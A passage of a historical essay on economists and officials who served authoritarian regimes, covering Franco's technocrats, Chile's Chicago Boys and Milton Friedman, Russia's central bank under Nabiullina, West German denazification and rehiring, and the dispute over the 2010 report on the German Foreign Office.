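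What is known of the technocrats' project at the time suggests that they meant to preserve the dictatorship. González-Fernández (2022), in *Los tecnócratas y la forja de redes tecnocráticas*, compares López Rodó with Marcello Caetano, who led a similar effort in Portugal, and finds that both hoped economic development would give their dictatorships a new source of legitimacy and so preserve their basic principles. *Technicians of the Spirit*, a Columbia University dissertation, describes the technocrats' ideal as a consumer society protected from parliamentary politics. López Rodó also helped persuade Franco to name Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. Juan Carlos's sponsors chose him to continue the regime, though he later helped to dismantle it.

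The reforms may still have helped democracy without the reformers intending it. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that economic growth makes a dictator safer by raising household incomes and government revenue, but also changes society in ways that make the regime harder to pass on. He looked at 21 rulers of non-democracies between 1875 and 2004 whose countries had become fairly rich under them. On average, the countries became slightly less democratic while these rulers were in power, but in three quarters of the cases political liberalisation followed in the decade after they left.

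Spain fits this pattern closely. If Treisman is right, the technocrats probably helped Franco stay in power until he died and made it harder for anyone after him to rule as he had.

### Chile's economists and the Brick

From the 1950s a programme with American government support trained Chilean economists at the University of Chicago, whose professors favoured free markets and tight control of the money supply. Chileans called these economists the Chicago Boys. In December 1972 naval officers worried about Salvador Allende's elected socialist government arranged for Sergio de Castro, Emilio Sanfuentes and others to write a policy document for a new regime, according to *Sebastian Edwards, The Chile Project*, a review of a recent history of the group. The document was so heavy that people called it *El Ladrillo*, the Brick. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973.

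The Chilean economists had prepared a programme for a new government, the Brick, before that government existed, unlike the German officials who simply kept their jobs in 1933. But the economists had little influence at first, because the generals preferred traditional industrialists and gradual change.

Inflation was still 369 per cent in 1974. On 21 March 1975 Milton Friedman, the best known of the Chicago professors, met General Augusto Pinochet, the head of the military government. Edwards's *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment* sets out the arithmetic behind Friedman's diagnosis. The government was printing money to cover a deficit of 10 per cent of GDP, but the public held money worth only about 3 per cent of GDP. Inflation had to cover the deficit by reducing the value of those holdings, which required a rate of about 330 per cent a year (10 divided by 3), close to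 the actual one.

Friedman recommended a "shock treatment" that would cut every budget item by 25 per cent. He warned of high unemployment but expected the severe difficulties to last only months. On 24 April the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced drastic cuts in spending and money creation. The government later opened the country to imports and privatised most banks and more than 500 state enterprises. Unemployment was around 20 per cent that September. By late 1977 the economy was growing at almost 10 per cent a year, though inflation was still 84 per cent.

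In June 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring inflation down further. *Milton Friedman in Chile* (Edwards and Montes, 2022) describes how this led to the crash.

1. Chilean prices kept rising faster than prices abroad, so at a fixed exchange rate imports became cheap and Chilean exports expensive.
2. Foreign loans covered the gap. The current account deficit, roughly the amount by which a country spends more abroad than it earns there, grew from about 6 per cent of GDP in 1980 to 16 per cent in 1982.
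3. In June 1982 the government had to devalue. Firms that had borrowed dollars suddenly owed far more in pesos, many went bankrupt, and the banks that had lent to them became insolvent.

The economy shrank by 14 per cent, and unemployment passed 25 per cent. Friedman had criticised adjustable pegs of this type for decades, but he avoided criticising Chile's when he visited again in November 1981. Edwards and Montes suggest he may have feared setting off the crisis himself.

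### The repression and the reforms

Official commissions after 1990 recognised about 3,200 people as killed or disappeared, and more than 38,000 as survivors of political imprisonment and torture. Roughly 200,000 people went into exile, according to The Nation's *40 Years Ago, This Chilean Exile Warned Us About the Shock Doctrine*.

Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, argued that these crimes were inseparable from the economic programme. In his August 1976 essay *Chile*, he attacked the convenient idea that economic freedom and political terror could "coexist without touching each other". Three weeks later an agent of Pinochet's secret police killed him and a colleague, Ronni Moffitt, with a car bomb in Washington.

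More than half of the deaths occurred in 1973, before the Chicago Boys controlled policy, so their programme cannot explain most of the killing. Letelier's argument is stronger for the following years. The secret police were still making opponents disappear while the government dismissed tens of thousands of its employees. The regime had also suppressed parties and unions, so the people who lost their jobs had almost no way to resist, and the economists benefited from this repression even if they ordered none of it.

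At a conference in Chile in 1981, a participant praised the military government for introducing free markets, and Friedman answered that a constitutional democracy could have made the same reforms. If he was right, the reforms are a weak justification for having served the dictatorship.

### What Friedman said at the time

Friedman had argued since 1962 that economic freedom was necessary for political freedom. During the 1975 visit he lectured at two Santiago universities on "the fragility of freedom", though the censored press barely mentioned it. By his own account, he mainly blamed Chile's troubles on forty years of growing state control and welfare. Edwards and Montes conclude that he said nothing about human rights abuses during the visit. The story that he told Pinochet directly that economic freedom would lead to political freedom comes from Rolf Lüders, a former student of his, who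 recalled it in a 2015 letter.

The best early evidence for the liberalisation claim is a letter that Friedman published in October 1975, after another professor had compared Pinochet to Hitler. He wrote that he disapproved of the junta but that it offered "more chance of a return to a democratic society" than a communist government would. He added that restoring democracy depended critically on the regime's success in improving the economy and ending inflation. He published this fourteen years before the first free presidential election, so he did not invent the argument afterwards. But Poland and Czechoslovakia, where he would have thought democracy had no hope of returning, became democracies at about the same time as Chile, which weakens his comparison with communism.

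In a January 1982 *Newsweek* column, Friedman reversed the argument and predicted that Chile's free markets would not last unless a civilian government committed to political liberty replaced the military. He thought the army's habit of command would destroy economic freedom, probably soon. That forecast failed too, because Pinochet wavered after the crash but then kept the market policies until he left office.

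Jacobin's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered on Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2023) accuses Friedman and the economist Friedrich Hayek of endorsing Pinochet's repression. This accusation goes too far in Friedman's case, because he called the regime unfree in print and in 1976 asked Pinochet to release a jailed former minister. A fairer criticism is that he gave a dictator professional advice and lent him a famous name, but said nothing about the torture while in Chile.

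Friedman's part in the 1975 programme is also uncertain. Edwards and Montes found that the government was already designing the shock treatment before he arrived. But according to Reason's *The Chicago Boys' Deal With the Devil*, Edwards has since changed his mind, and argues in his 2023 book that some of the Chicago Boys systematically played down Friedman's influence on the programme.

### Did growth end the two dictatorships?

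Voters approved Pinochet's constitution in September 1980, during the boom, in a plebiscite held under the state of emergency and without electoral registers. It kept him in power for eight years and required another plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have eight more. The boom therefore probably helped him entrench himself. The crash then brought mass protests, which he survived, though they came closer to removing him early than prosperity had.

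On 5 October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters rejected Pinochet, although the economy was growing at 7.3 per cent and unemployment had fallen below 10 per cent. The following year the opposition's candidate, Patricio Aylwin, beat Hernán Büchi, the finance minister who had managed the recovery, for the presidency. Growth may have made the generals more willing to accept defeat, because they could expect the economic system to survive. But the constitution had fixed the timetable, and the opposition had to organise itself and win the vote.

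| | Spain | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Main reform programme | 1959 | 1975 |
| First free national election | 1977 | 1989 |
| Years between them | 18 | 14 |
| Immediate occasion for change | Franco's death | Pinochet's defeat in the plebiscite |
| What the reformers' chief politician did next | López Rodó helped found a conservative party | Büchi ran for president and lost |

Studies of many countries disagree on whether economic development brings democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in the 1990s that rising income helps existing democracies survive but does not bring dictatorships down. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, concluded that development does make a transition to democracy more likely. They used the example of Chile and Benin, which were both dictatorships in 1985, when Chile's income per head was about three times Benin's. Yet Benin held free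 elections in 1991, little more than a year after Chile. In some statistical tests, the link between income and democracy disappears once researchers allow for lasting differences between countries. Debowicz et al. (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, found that rising income reduces political liberties in poor countries and increases them in rich ones.

Chile's later success is better evidence for the economic policies than for the claim about freedom. Edwards and Montes point out that in the early 1980s Chile, Costa Rica and Ecuador had almost the same income per head, about 3,670 dollars. By 2017 Chile had reached 24,635 dollars, Costa Rica 17,044 and Ecuador 11,617. But most of those years came after 1990, when elected governments in Chile kept and extended the reforms, and Costa Rica was a democracy throughout. The comparison's starting period also includes Chile's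 slump.

In Spain, the economists probably prolonged Franco's rule but made another dictatorship after him less likely. Their effect in Chile is harder to judge because the same group produced a boom, a collapse and a recovery within a decade. An economist could not honestly have promised a political prisoner in Spain in 1960 or Chile in 1975 that reform would bring freedom.

### Elvira Nabiullina's decision to stay

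Many Russian officials had their own version of the liberalisation claim. They believed that a rational state, able to learn and to balance interests, could emerge under Vladimir Putin despite the authoritarian system. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Didn't the Ukraine War Turn Russia's Ruling Class Against Putin?* (2025) calls this idea "autocratic modernization" and describes it as an obvious failure. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, officials who stayed mostly argued instead that they were preventing something worse.

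Elvira Nabiullina had headed Russia's central bank since 2013 and was highly respected abroad for controlling inflation. In March 2022 Bloomberg, citing four people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that she had tried to resign and that Putin had told her to stay (*Russia Central Bank Chief Wanted Out Over Ukraine, Putin Said No*, NDTV, 2022). Eight current and former employees of the bank told Lyutova that they did not believe the report (*The banker's dilemma*, 2022). On the first day of the war Nabiullina reportedly told her staff to keep resignations to a minimum and work together "to save everyone". Fewer than 50 of almost 50,000 employees left in the first few months.

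The bank raised its main interest rate to 20 per cent on 28 February 2022, stopped people withdrawing foreign currency and limited transfers abroad. Exporters had to exchange 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles. These measures prevented a run on the banks, and the rouble recovered.

Konstantin Sonin, an economist at the University of Chicago, urged Ksenia Yudaeva, Nabiullina's first deputy, to resign. He told her that the bank's staff were working for the war, and compared them to Hjalmar Schacht, who had financed Hitler's rearmament. By Sonin's account, Yudaeva replied that people at the bank were very interested in Schacht. But she said that if she or Nabiullina left, Putin would appoint Sergey Glazyev, who wanted to freeze consumer prices and fix the exchange rate, and millions of ordinary Russians would suffer. Friends of another economist, Oleg Itskhoki, compared their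 work at the bank to that of air-defence officers protecting the country from missiles.

Both sides point to the same achievement, a stable currency, which protects pensions and savings but also lets the government pay soldiers and buy weapons. The worse Nabiullina's replacement would be, the more her staying helps both ordinary Russians and the war effort. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a financial crisis would shorten the war, which nobody knows. A former employee told Lyutova it was foolish to think that Nabiullina's departure would make the Kremlin change course. Sonin objected to helping, so his case does not depend on whether her departure would have that effect.

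Ruben Enikolopov, an economist in Barcelona who sympathised with the bank's dilemma, said the argument about protecting the population would collapse if the bank stopped fighting inflation and began covering the government's deficit, because everyone would then pay for the war through higher prices. In a 2014 television interview, Nabiullina had said that if the government put pressure on her in hard times, she would not resist, but would convince herself that her decisions were what the economy needed. An official who expects to persuade herself in this way is unlikely to notice when her reason for staying no longer holds.

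### Prokopenko's officials and the position in 2026

Alexandra Prokopenko, an adviser at Russia's central bank, resigned after the invasion of Ukraine and left Russia in March 2022. For *From Sovereigns to Servants*, published in Russian in December 2025, she interviewed officials and businesspeople, many of them old acquaintances. She said in an interview in Columbia Gorge News that none of them supported the war and none risked saying so publicly. One said that speaking out would change nothing and added, "And besides, it's scary."

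Prokopenko found that fear and Western sanctions kept officials obedient. The sanctions had angered them and made it harder to leave. The officials feared for their lives and property, and they feared what she calls "social death", because people stopped calling those who lost their posts. Some also did not want to give up comfortable jobs, or thought Russia needed their skills in a crisis. In her account, these technocrats no longer made policy but managed the results of decisions Putin had made without them.

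Prokopenko was a former colleague who opposed the war, and her sources spoke to her anonymously, so they had some reason to exaggerate their doubts. Like inner emigration among German officials, their private opposition made no difference to their work. But Prokopenko recorded it while the regime was still in power, whereas most German officials described theirs only after 1945.

Nabiullina was still governor in December 2026. She said that month that a peak interest rate of 21 per cent had worked, bringing underlying inflation down to between 4 and 5 per cent, according to Kommersant's *Набиуллина* (2026). The bank had since cut the rate to 14 per cent and paused. In June she had missed several public events, including a meeting with Putin about inflation, prompting rumours that she was resigning. Meduza's *Russia's Central Bank chief disappears from public view as resignation rumors swirl*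 (2026) reported, without confirming it, an anonymous source's claim that she would serve out her term only if Russia did not impose martial law, under which the authorities might treat a resignation as treason. She returned on 19 June and said she had had a cold.

Her third term ends on 24 June 2027, and the law does not allow a fourth, though officials have not ruled out changing it. Putin must nominate a successor by March, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Chief Skips SPIEF After Calling in Sick* (2026). In June the Russian press named three possible successors: Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official and former economy minister, and the heads of two state banks, Pyotr Fradkov and Andrei Kostin. It did not name Glazyev, whom Yudaeva had cited in 2022 as the reason to stay.

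## How the claim helped officials return to office in West Germany

In West Germany after 1945, panels of local people decided whether dismissed officials could resume their careers, and they considered what the officials said they had secretly thought and done. Private doubts about the fallen regime therefore became useful to these officials, whereas the Russian officials who confided their doubts to Alexandra Prokopenko gain nothing from them while Putin is in power.

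### Questionnaires, panels and categories

In 1945 the American occupation authorities gave anyone who held or wanted a responsible job a questionnaire with 131 questions, including ones about party offices, income, publications and how the person had voted in November 1932. The Americans dismissed people largely on the basis of their answers. In March 1946 the Germans took over the vetting under a new law. Every adult in the American zone had to fill in a shorter form, and prosecutors sent the doubtful cases to local panels called *Spruchkammern*. The panels could class a person as a major offender, offender, lesser offender, follower or exonerated.

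The American High Commissioner John McCloy (1950) reported in *Der aktuelle Stand der Entnazifizierung* that the zone had registered 13.4 million people by September 1950. The denazification law applied to 3.67 million of them, more than 27 per cent of the adult population. Members of the hearing panels had to know the district and be known as opponents of Nazism. Trained lawyers were hard to find for this work because so many had dealt with the Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings*.

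Prosecutors amnestied almost 2.5 million people without a hearing, mainly the young, the poor and the disabled, and dropped another 250,000 cases. The following shares for the rest come from McCloy's figures.

| Panel's decision, American zone | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major offender | 1,698 | 0.2% |
| Offender | 22,598 | 2.4% |
| Lesser offender | 106,995 | 11.2% |
| Follower | 487,996 | 50.9% |
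| Exonerated | 18,571 | 1.9% |
| Amnestied | 320,713 | 33.5% |

The American zone was the strictest of the three western zones. In the French zone, only 0.1 per cent of those examined were placed in the top two categories, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones*. The British handled those two categories themselves and published no figures. German panels in the British zone exonerated many people who would have been classed as followers elsewhere.

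### The testimonials

The 1946 law presumed that anyone who had held certain ranks was an offender until he proved otherwise. To be exonerated, he had to have resisted actively, as far as his strength allowed, and to have suffered for it. Repeatedly helping victims of persecution also counted in his favour. So people collected signed statements from pastors, colleagues and neighbours, and if possible from a Jewish acquaintance. Germans called these statements *Persilscheine*, after a washing powder. Anyone who had been cleared could write one for his former superior.

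Only people who knew the accused could write him a testimonial, and the people who knew a ministry official were mostly his friends and colleagues. The people harmed by his decrees had never met him, and many were dead or abroad. A Jewish family he had protected could truthfully describe his help, but nobody could speak in the same way for the thousands affected by his decrees. Himmler had complained in his Posen speech of 4 October 1943 that every one of 80 million Germans had his one decent Jew. He plainly thought such attachments were common among people who otherwise supported the persecution. The judges in the Ministries Case refused to acquit anyone for kindness to individuals, but the local panels gave it considerable weight.

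McCloy noticed something similar in how the panels treated rich and poor Nazis. An employer who was a convinced Nazi and had given the party large sums might have been kind to his workers, and his neighbours on the panel had no complaint against him. A cobbler or postman who had denounced people to the Gestapo got a heavier penalty. McCloy thought it was too much to expect ordinary people to conclude that the Gestapo could not have flourished without the employer's donations. A polite state secretary who had never threatened anyone in his street had the same advantage as the employer.

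The panels fully exonerated fewer than one person in fifty, so they did not believe everything they read. A testimonial more often helped to move someone down a category or two, so that a presumed offender became a follower and paid a fine. Delay also helped the accused, because the panels dealt with many of the minor cases first. By the time they reached the serious ones, McCloy wrote, Germans were too tired of the whole business to care whether justice was done.

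The historian Lutz Niethammer called the panels "follower factories". Thomas Schlemmer and Susanna Schrafstetter, in their introduction to *After Nazism* (2021), think this goes too far, because the panels imposed substantial fines, kept former Nazis out of circulation in the crucial first years and made the regime's crimes public. McCloy's table lists nearly 573,000 fines and 23,616 people permanently barred from public office. But through the procedure much of the population also learned to describe their past as secret opposition, and many families kept believing this. When the US National Archives put about 12 million party membership cards online in March 2026, a historian told AFP that a high proportion of Germans think their grandparents tried to help the persecuted, but that the true figure is below 1 per cent (*Nazi party records shatter German family myths*, Taipei Times, 2026).

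### The law under Article 131

Article 131 of the 1949 constitution required parliament to settle the rights of people who had been in public service on 8 May 1945 and had since lost their posts for reasons outside ordinary civil service law. In April 1951 parliament passed a law to do this, with two abstentions and no votes against. All the large parties wanted the votes of the people who would benefit.

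The law covered well over 300,000 people. Many were career soldiers or officials who had fled the lost eastern territories, and their jobs no longer existed. Officials dismissed in denazification were a smaller group but gained similar rights. Public employers had to fill at least a fifth of their posts with people covered by the law, and paid a levy if they fell short. A companion law, also dated 11 May 1951, compensated officials whom the Nazis had driven out of public service.

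The Article 131 law excluded people whom a panel had placed in the top two categories, as well as most former Gestapo members. In the American zone, these two categories contained 24,296 people, or 2.5 per cent of those whose cases went to a panel. Testimonials that got an official classed as a lesser offender instead of an offender could therefore save his career.

### What the ministry studies found

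Since 2005, German ministries have commissioned nearly two dozen studies of their own staff. Samuel Miner's overview for the American Historical Association (2025) reports that in most ministries in the 1950s, about half of the senior officials had belonged to the Nazi Party, and in some ministries 80 per cent or more had.

| Institution | Period | Former Nazi Party members |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Ministry, senior officials | 1957 | 77% |
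| Federal Prosecutor's Office | 1950s | about 75% |
| Interior Ministry, senior officials | 1961 | 67% |
| Chancellery, senior officials | 1949–63 | up to 38% |

The Justice Ministry's share was higher than under Hitler, according to Digital Journal's *Most post-WWII German justice officials were ex-Nazis*. DW's *Germany* (2021) gives the figure for the prosecutors.

Andreas Wirsching, one of the historians in charge of the Interior Ministry study, summarises its results in *After Nazism*. The ministry employed fewer former party members in its first years, while the Allies still had influence. The share rose after Robert Lehr became minister in 1950 and the Article 131 law took effect. A small circle of men who had known one another in Hitler's interior ministry controlled appointments, and a recommendation from one of them usually outweighed a candidate's record. Many of these officials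 believed that they had kept their distance from the regime or had prevented worse. Wirsching argues that they must still count as compromised because of the functions they had performed.

Nazi Party membership is a limited measure of an official's guilt. Historians distinguish the formal guilt of membership from the material guilt of what a person did, and far fewer officials were guilty in the second sense. Only about 4 per cent of the Interior Ministry's senior officials had joined the party before 1933. Counting members also leaves out Karl Hettlage, who never joined but had been Albert Speer's right-hand man and became state secretary in the Finance Ministry in 1959.

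Gerhard Scheffler's career shows how little the screening could reveal. As mayor of German-occupied Posen, he was involved in the extermination policy in that region. After the war he hid under the name Dr Otto Jungfer, reappeared when the risk of prosecution had fallen, and was exonerated in 1949. The Interior Ministry hired him the next year without asking about his past, and in 1956 he became head of its social affairs department. His private notes show that he remained a Nazi by conviction but took care "never to catch attention". He served the democratic state obediently while privately rejecting it, much as other men had served Hitler despite private reservations.

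### Hans Globke

Globke, a Catholic lawyer, worked in the interior ministry until 1945. In 1936 he and Wilhelm Stuckart published a commentary explaining to registrars and judges whom the Nuremberg Laws covered and what they prohibited. He later worked on the rules that forced Jews to add "Israel" or "Sara" to their names. He never joined the Nazi Party, though he applied in 1940 and was rejected because he had belonged to the Catholic Centre Party.

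Globke said he had stayed because church circles asked him to, so that he could warn them of planned measures and help people in danger. Konrad von Preysing, the bishop of Berlin and a firm opponent of the regime, confirmed that Globke had passed him information. Members of the conservative resistance also vouched for Globke. His supporters argued that the commentary had interpreted the laws as mildly as their wording allowed.

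Preysing's word is good evidence that Globke helped the church. It does not show that Globke would have resigned without the bishop's encouragement to stay, and few of his colleagues resigned. The objection to the commentary also remains, because even where it was mild, it made the persecution easier to administer. Globke testified in the Ministries Case that he had known Jews were being killed in large numbers, yet he had remained in the ministry.

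A panel in the British zone exonerated Hans Globke in 1947. He joined the Chancellery in 1949 under Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, and ran it as state secretary from 1953 to 1963. In 1961, when Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem threatened to draw attention to Globke, his defenders had Bernhard Lösener's memoir published. Lösener was dead, so nobody could question him about his claim that the racial law desk had restrained the party. The claim also helped Globke, because if Lösener had been softening the Nuremberg Laws he drafted, a colleague who explained them could hardly seem worse.

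West German intelligence also had an agent on Eichmann's defence team, partly to keep Globke's name out of the trial. This was apparently unnecessary, because Eichmann seemed never to have heard of Globke, according to i24NEWS's *How West German intelligence manipulated the Eichmann trial*. In 1963 an East German court sentenced Globke in his absence to life imprisonment. Because the trial was propaganda, West Germans could more easily dismiss the accurate charges along with the false ones.

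*Das Kanzleramt* (2025), the largest study of Globke's Chancellery, argues that he gave most West Germans a model for explaining their own past, by saying that they had gone along with the regime but had harmed nobody and had inwardly opposed it. The historian Patrick Wagner, who reviewed the book, finds this convincing, although he thinks Globke's personal role under the Nazis remains open to debate. Globke applied the same model when hiring. He kept out what he called "real criminals" and expected candidates to present themselves as unpolitical experts, but he did not want to know the details of what they had done.

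### Did the new state need them?

Adenauer's best-known justification for employing former Nazi officials was that one does not pour away dirty water before one has clean. Like the claim to have prevented worse, this argument depends on who the replacements would have been. Gunnar Take, who wrote the part of *Das Kanzleramt* on personnel, found that suitable replacements were available. The administration that the Americans and British had set up for their combined zones employed qualified people with hardly any Nazi past, but Globke mostly passed them over for men who had served in Hitler's ministries.

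He and Adenauer also preferred such men, who had stayed and said they were inwardly opposed, to older officials who had withdrawn from service after 1933, according to Harici, a Turkish news site that reported Take's findings. In *Germansplaining*, Koch cites research at Kassel University on 334 ministers and top officials of the early Federal Republic. Only 17 are known to have belonged to the resistance, and 21 had been in prison under the Nazis.

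Take's finding is strongest for the Chancellery, which needed a small staff. A few hundred untainted lawyers could not have run a whole country's courts, schools and tax offices. There is also a political argument for rehiring, because millions of excluded people with a grievance could have been dangerous to a new state. Peter Altmaier, who ran the Chancellery under Angela Merkel, argues that Adenauer wanted everyone to accept democracy, including the many who had supported Hitler. The Institute for Contemporary History's *German Federal Chancellary* allows that compromised officials and an authoritarian chancellor may have won over a population used to dictatorship.

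The rehired officials did not try to restore Nazism, and most adapted. Wirsching largely credits the constitutional court, the parliamentary opposition and a critical press, which forced the ministries to change. Scheffler's caution suggests that fear of exposure and a secure pension also encouraged officials to adapt. The outcome makes the rehiring look less dangerous than it might have been, but it doesn't show that these particular men were needed. East Germany's interior ministry functioned with 14 per cent former Nazis, though it served another dictatorship.

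The policy harmed others. Former Nazi lawyers in the Justice Ministry protected one another, which helps explain why so few war criminals went to prison, according to The Local's *Most of post-war justice ministry were Nazis* (2016). In the Interior Ministry, Kurt Breull, a former judge known for antisemitic rulings, took charge of the law on foreigners. A judge there, evidently Breull, tried to deport Jews who had come back from Israel by classing them as illegal immigrants. The Local reports that the government stopped him after four people had been deported, because it feared the reaction abroad. The ministry's social affairs department wanted powers to detain adults it considered "at social risk".

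Wirsching traces much of the ministries' authoritarian outlook to the decades before 1933 rather than to Nazism. Wagner warns against judging the 1950s by present ideals of democracy. He would like to see Globke's Chancellery compared with the British prime minister's office of the same years, since many Western governments were paternalistic then. That comparison would fairly test the charge that Adenauer governed in a "semi-authoritarian" way. It would not help in judging the deportations or the failed prosecutions, where officials with a Nazi past were deciding what happened to the regime's victims and to their own former colleagues.

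## The 2010 historians' report on the German Foreign Office and the dispute over it

In 2005 the Foreign Office became the first German ministry to commission a study of its own Nazi past. Its diplomats had said that their ministry was a centre of opposition, a bolder claim than that of the men of Globke's Chancellery, who mostly said that they had harmed nobody. In a 1979 pamphlet, the ministry still said that its "tenacious" resistance to the Nazis' plans had gained time but had not been able to prevent the worst.

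### How diplomats built the legend

In June 1945 Herbert Blankenhorn, a diplomat in American custody, wrote his captors a report on the Foreign Office. He described Ernst von Weizsäcker as the leader of professional diplomats who had fought a long, losing battle against ignorant Nazi newcomers. He also listed 30 "outspoken opponents of the regime", including himself. By October two colleagues had given the Americans similar lists. Together the lists named 83 people, but only three were on all of them.

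Fritz Kolbe had already given the Americans a different list. He managed the office of a senior ambassador, and since August 1943 he had been smuggling secret documents to American intelligence in Switzerland. In April 1945 he assessed the staff still in Berlin. Of the 104 above clerical rank, he classed 9 as anti-Nazi, 28 as employable after a warning and 67 as unsuitable. Only one of his nine anti-Nazis was on any of the other lists. Kolbe may have been too harsh, but he had risked his life working against the regime and was not trying to get his colleagues rehired.

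Wilhelm Melchers, who had run the Near East desk, supplied the most useful testimony for the legend. In February 1946 he wrote that Adam von Trott zu Solz, one of the July plotters, had told him two days before the attempt on Hitler that the ministry's staff were still "healthy" at the core. The regime had executed Trott, so nobody could check this with him. When the Americans put Weizsäcker on trial, Melchers and other former colleagues defended him, and his lawyer, Hellmut Becker, ran the defence partly as a publicity campaign. His former colleagues argued that the professionals had stayed to prevent worse, that the incriminating papers they had signed changed nothing, and that newcomers such as Martin Luther and Franz Rademacher had handled the persecution of the Jews. The judges convicted Weizsäcker, but much of the West German public believed his defenders.

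Christopher Browning's *The Final Solution and the German Foreign Office* (1978) and a 1987 book by Hans-Jürgen Döscher had already documented how diplomats helped to deport Jews, but Browning's book did not appear in German until 2010.

### The revolt of the mummies

In May 2003 the ministry's staff magazine published a respectful obituary of Franz Nüßlein, a former consul general who had been a lawyer with power over life and death in German-occupied Prague. Marga Henseler, an 84-year-old former employee, sent a letter of protest to the foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, according to Bauer's *The Myth of Nazi Germany's Foreign Ministry*. She held Nüßlein responsible for many executions because he had refused reprieves.

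Mentel (2018), in *Die Debatte um „Das Amt und die Vergangenheit" und ihre Folgen*, explains that the magazine had copied the details from Nüßlein's personnel file without checking them, and that the file was incomplete and partly false. Henseler's letter reached Fischer only after she went through the chancellor's office. In September 2003 Fischer banned such honours for anyone who had belonged to the Nazi Party or its organisations.

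The public learned of the ban in January 2005, when a retired ambassador, Heinz Schneppen, complained in the leading conservative newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. He had been expecting an obituary of Franz Krapf, a well-known ambassador who had once belonged to the SS. Well over a hundred former ambassadors and state secretaries signed a large death notice for Krapf there. People in the ministry called its pensioners "mummies", so the press called the protest the revolt of the mummies. When serving diplomats also publicly accused Fischer of setting himself up as a judge, he appointed a commission of historians.

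The commission's final members were Eckart Conze and Norbert Frei from Germany, Peter Hayes from the United States and Moshe Zimmermann from Israel. They worked with twelve researchers and spent 1.1 million euros. Their 880-page book, *Das Amt und die Vergangenheit* (The Ministry and the Past), came out on 28 October 2010 and sold 80,000 copies.

### What the commission found

The four historians concluded that diplomats had known about the persecution and murder of the Jews and had taken part in them. In 1933 only one ambassador, Friedrich Wilhelm von Prittwitz in Washington, resigned on principle. When deportations from Germany began, the ministry asked the SS for advance notice so it could prepare misleading answers to foreign enquiries. Reports from the killing squads, including the numbers of dead, circulated among the ministry's department heads.

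In 1941 Felix Benzler, the ministry's representative in Belgrade, wanted to be rid of 8,000 Jews, and in October the ministry sent Rademacher, its specialist in Jewish affairs, to help. On his expenses form Rademacher gave the purpose of the journey as "Liquidation of Jews in Belgrade". He evidently did not expect this to surprise the people who processed the form. Benzler was a long-serving career diplomat, so the newcomers were not solely to blame in this case.

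One of Rademacher's assistants, Herbert Müller, handled an enquiry from the German Red Cross about sending food to Jews in the Lodz ghetto. He told the legal department that the planned "Final Solution" did not allow such shipments. Müller rejoined the Foreign Office in 1951 without mentioning this job, and later became ambassador to Portugal.

The commission found very few real opponents among the career diplomats. Hans Bernd von Haeften knew of the July plot, and Rudolf von Scheliha passed on information about the murders; the regime executed both. In Budapest in 1944, Gerhart Feine worked with a Swiss vice-consul to place 50,000 Jews under Swiss protection. Trott and Georg Duckwitz, who had warned the Danes, were outsiders whom the ministry had recruited for special tasks. Frei and Hayes wrote that one could count the genuine resisters among 6,500 employees on one's hands. That total is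 doubtful, but opponents would be a tiny minority even if it were half as large. The historian Martin Kröger, in a chapter of Hürter and Mayer's *Das Auswärtige Amt in der NS-Diktatur*, traced the commission's exact figure of 6,458 to a 1959 article that gave no source.

A new Foreign Office was founded in 1951, and former Nazi Party members soon made up a larger share of it than party members had of the old one in 1937. The table's figure for 1950 comes from Brechtken's *Mehr als Historikergeplänkel* (2015), and the others come from the commission.

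| Group | Date | Former Nazi Party members |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff of the future ministry in Bonn | 1950 | 55 of 96 |
| Senior recruits surveyed by a parliamentary committee | 1952 | almost half of 237 |
| Re-employed staff of the old ministry | 1952 | 69% of 129 |
| Whole senior service | 1954 | 325 people |

More than half of the former party members in the senior service in 1952 had never been diplomats before, although defenders of this policy said that the new state needed experienced diplomats. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who had rehired officials who supported the regime, told parliament in October 1952 to stop "sniffing around for Nazis". Brechtken reports that Adenauer said in private that he would not have gone on working under the Nazis, partly because the cooperation of so many people gave the regime a means of achieving its aims. This was close to Arendt's argument about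 support.

### Disputes over fact: who took the initiative, and when

Much of the criticism concerned two short passages. The first was about a memorandum that Emil Schumburg, Rademacher's predecessor, sent to all German missions in January 1939. Schumburg wrote that the Jewish question would not end for Germany even when the last Jew had left, and that German diplomacy should encourage antisemitism abroad. The commission took this as a call for either a Jewish reservation or physical annihilation.

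Zimmermann (2011), in *Secrets and Revelations*, defended this interpretation and challenged critics to offer another. In Browning's alternative account of the memorandum, Schumburg wanted to drive Jews out by persecuting and ruining them. This better fits the sentences Zimmermann quotes, which are about emigration and do not mention killing. Johannes Hürter objected that the regime did not decide on mass murder until 1941, so diplomats could not have known of the decision in 1939.

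The second passage said that the ministry's leaders were directly involved in the decision on the "Final Solution", and that a meeting between Hitler and Ribbentrop on 17 September 1941 sealed the fate of the German Jews. No record of the meeting exists, so Zimmermann relied on the events around it. In August an adviser at the Paris embassy had recommended deporting the Jews to the East, the ambassador met Hitler on 16 September, and on 18 September Himmler announced that Hitler had ordered the deportation of Jews from Germany. But Zimmermann also said that other leading Nazis were pressing Hitler to deport the German Jews, so the sequence does not show that the diplomats' influence was decisive. He conceded that ordinary readers might reasonably find the passage too categorical.

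The historian Daniel Koerfer called the idea that the ministry had taken the initiative sheer nonsense. In the interview *Das Amt und die "Vergangenheit"* (2010), he pointed out that Göring had confirmed Reinhard Heydrich's authority over the matter in writing that summer, and that Ribbentrop's standing was already falling. In *Am Ende nur noch Opfer*, an interview with the Berlin newspaper taz, the historian Ulrich Herbert said he thought the ministry had been drawn into the decisions of autumn 1941, though not as a central actor.

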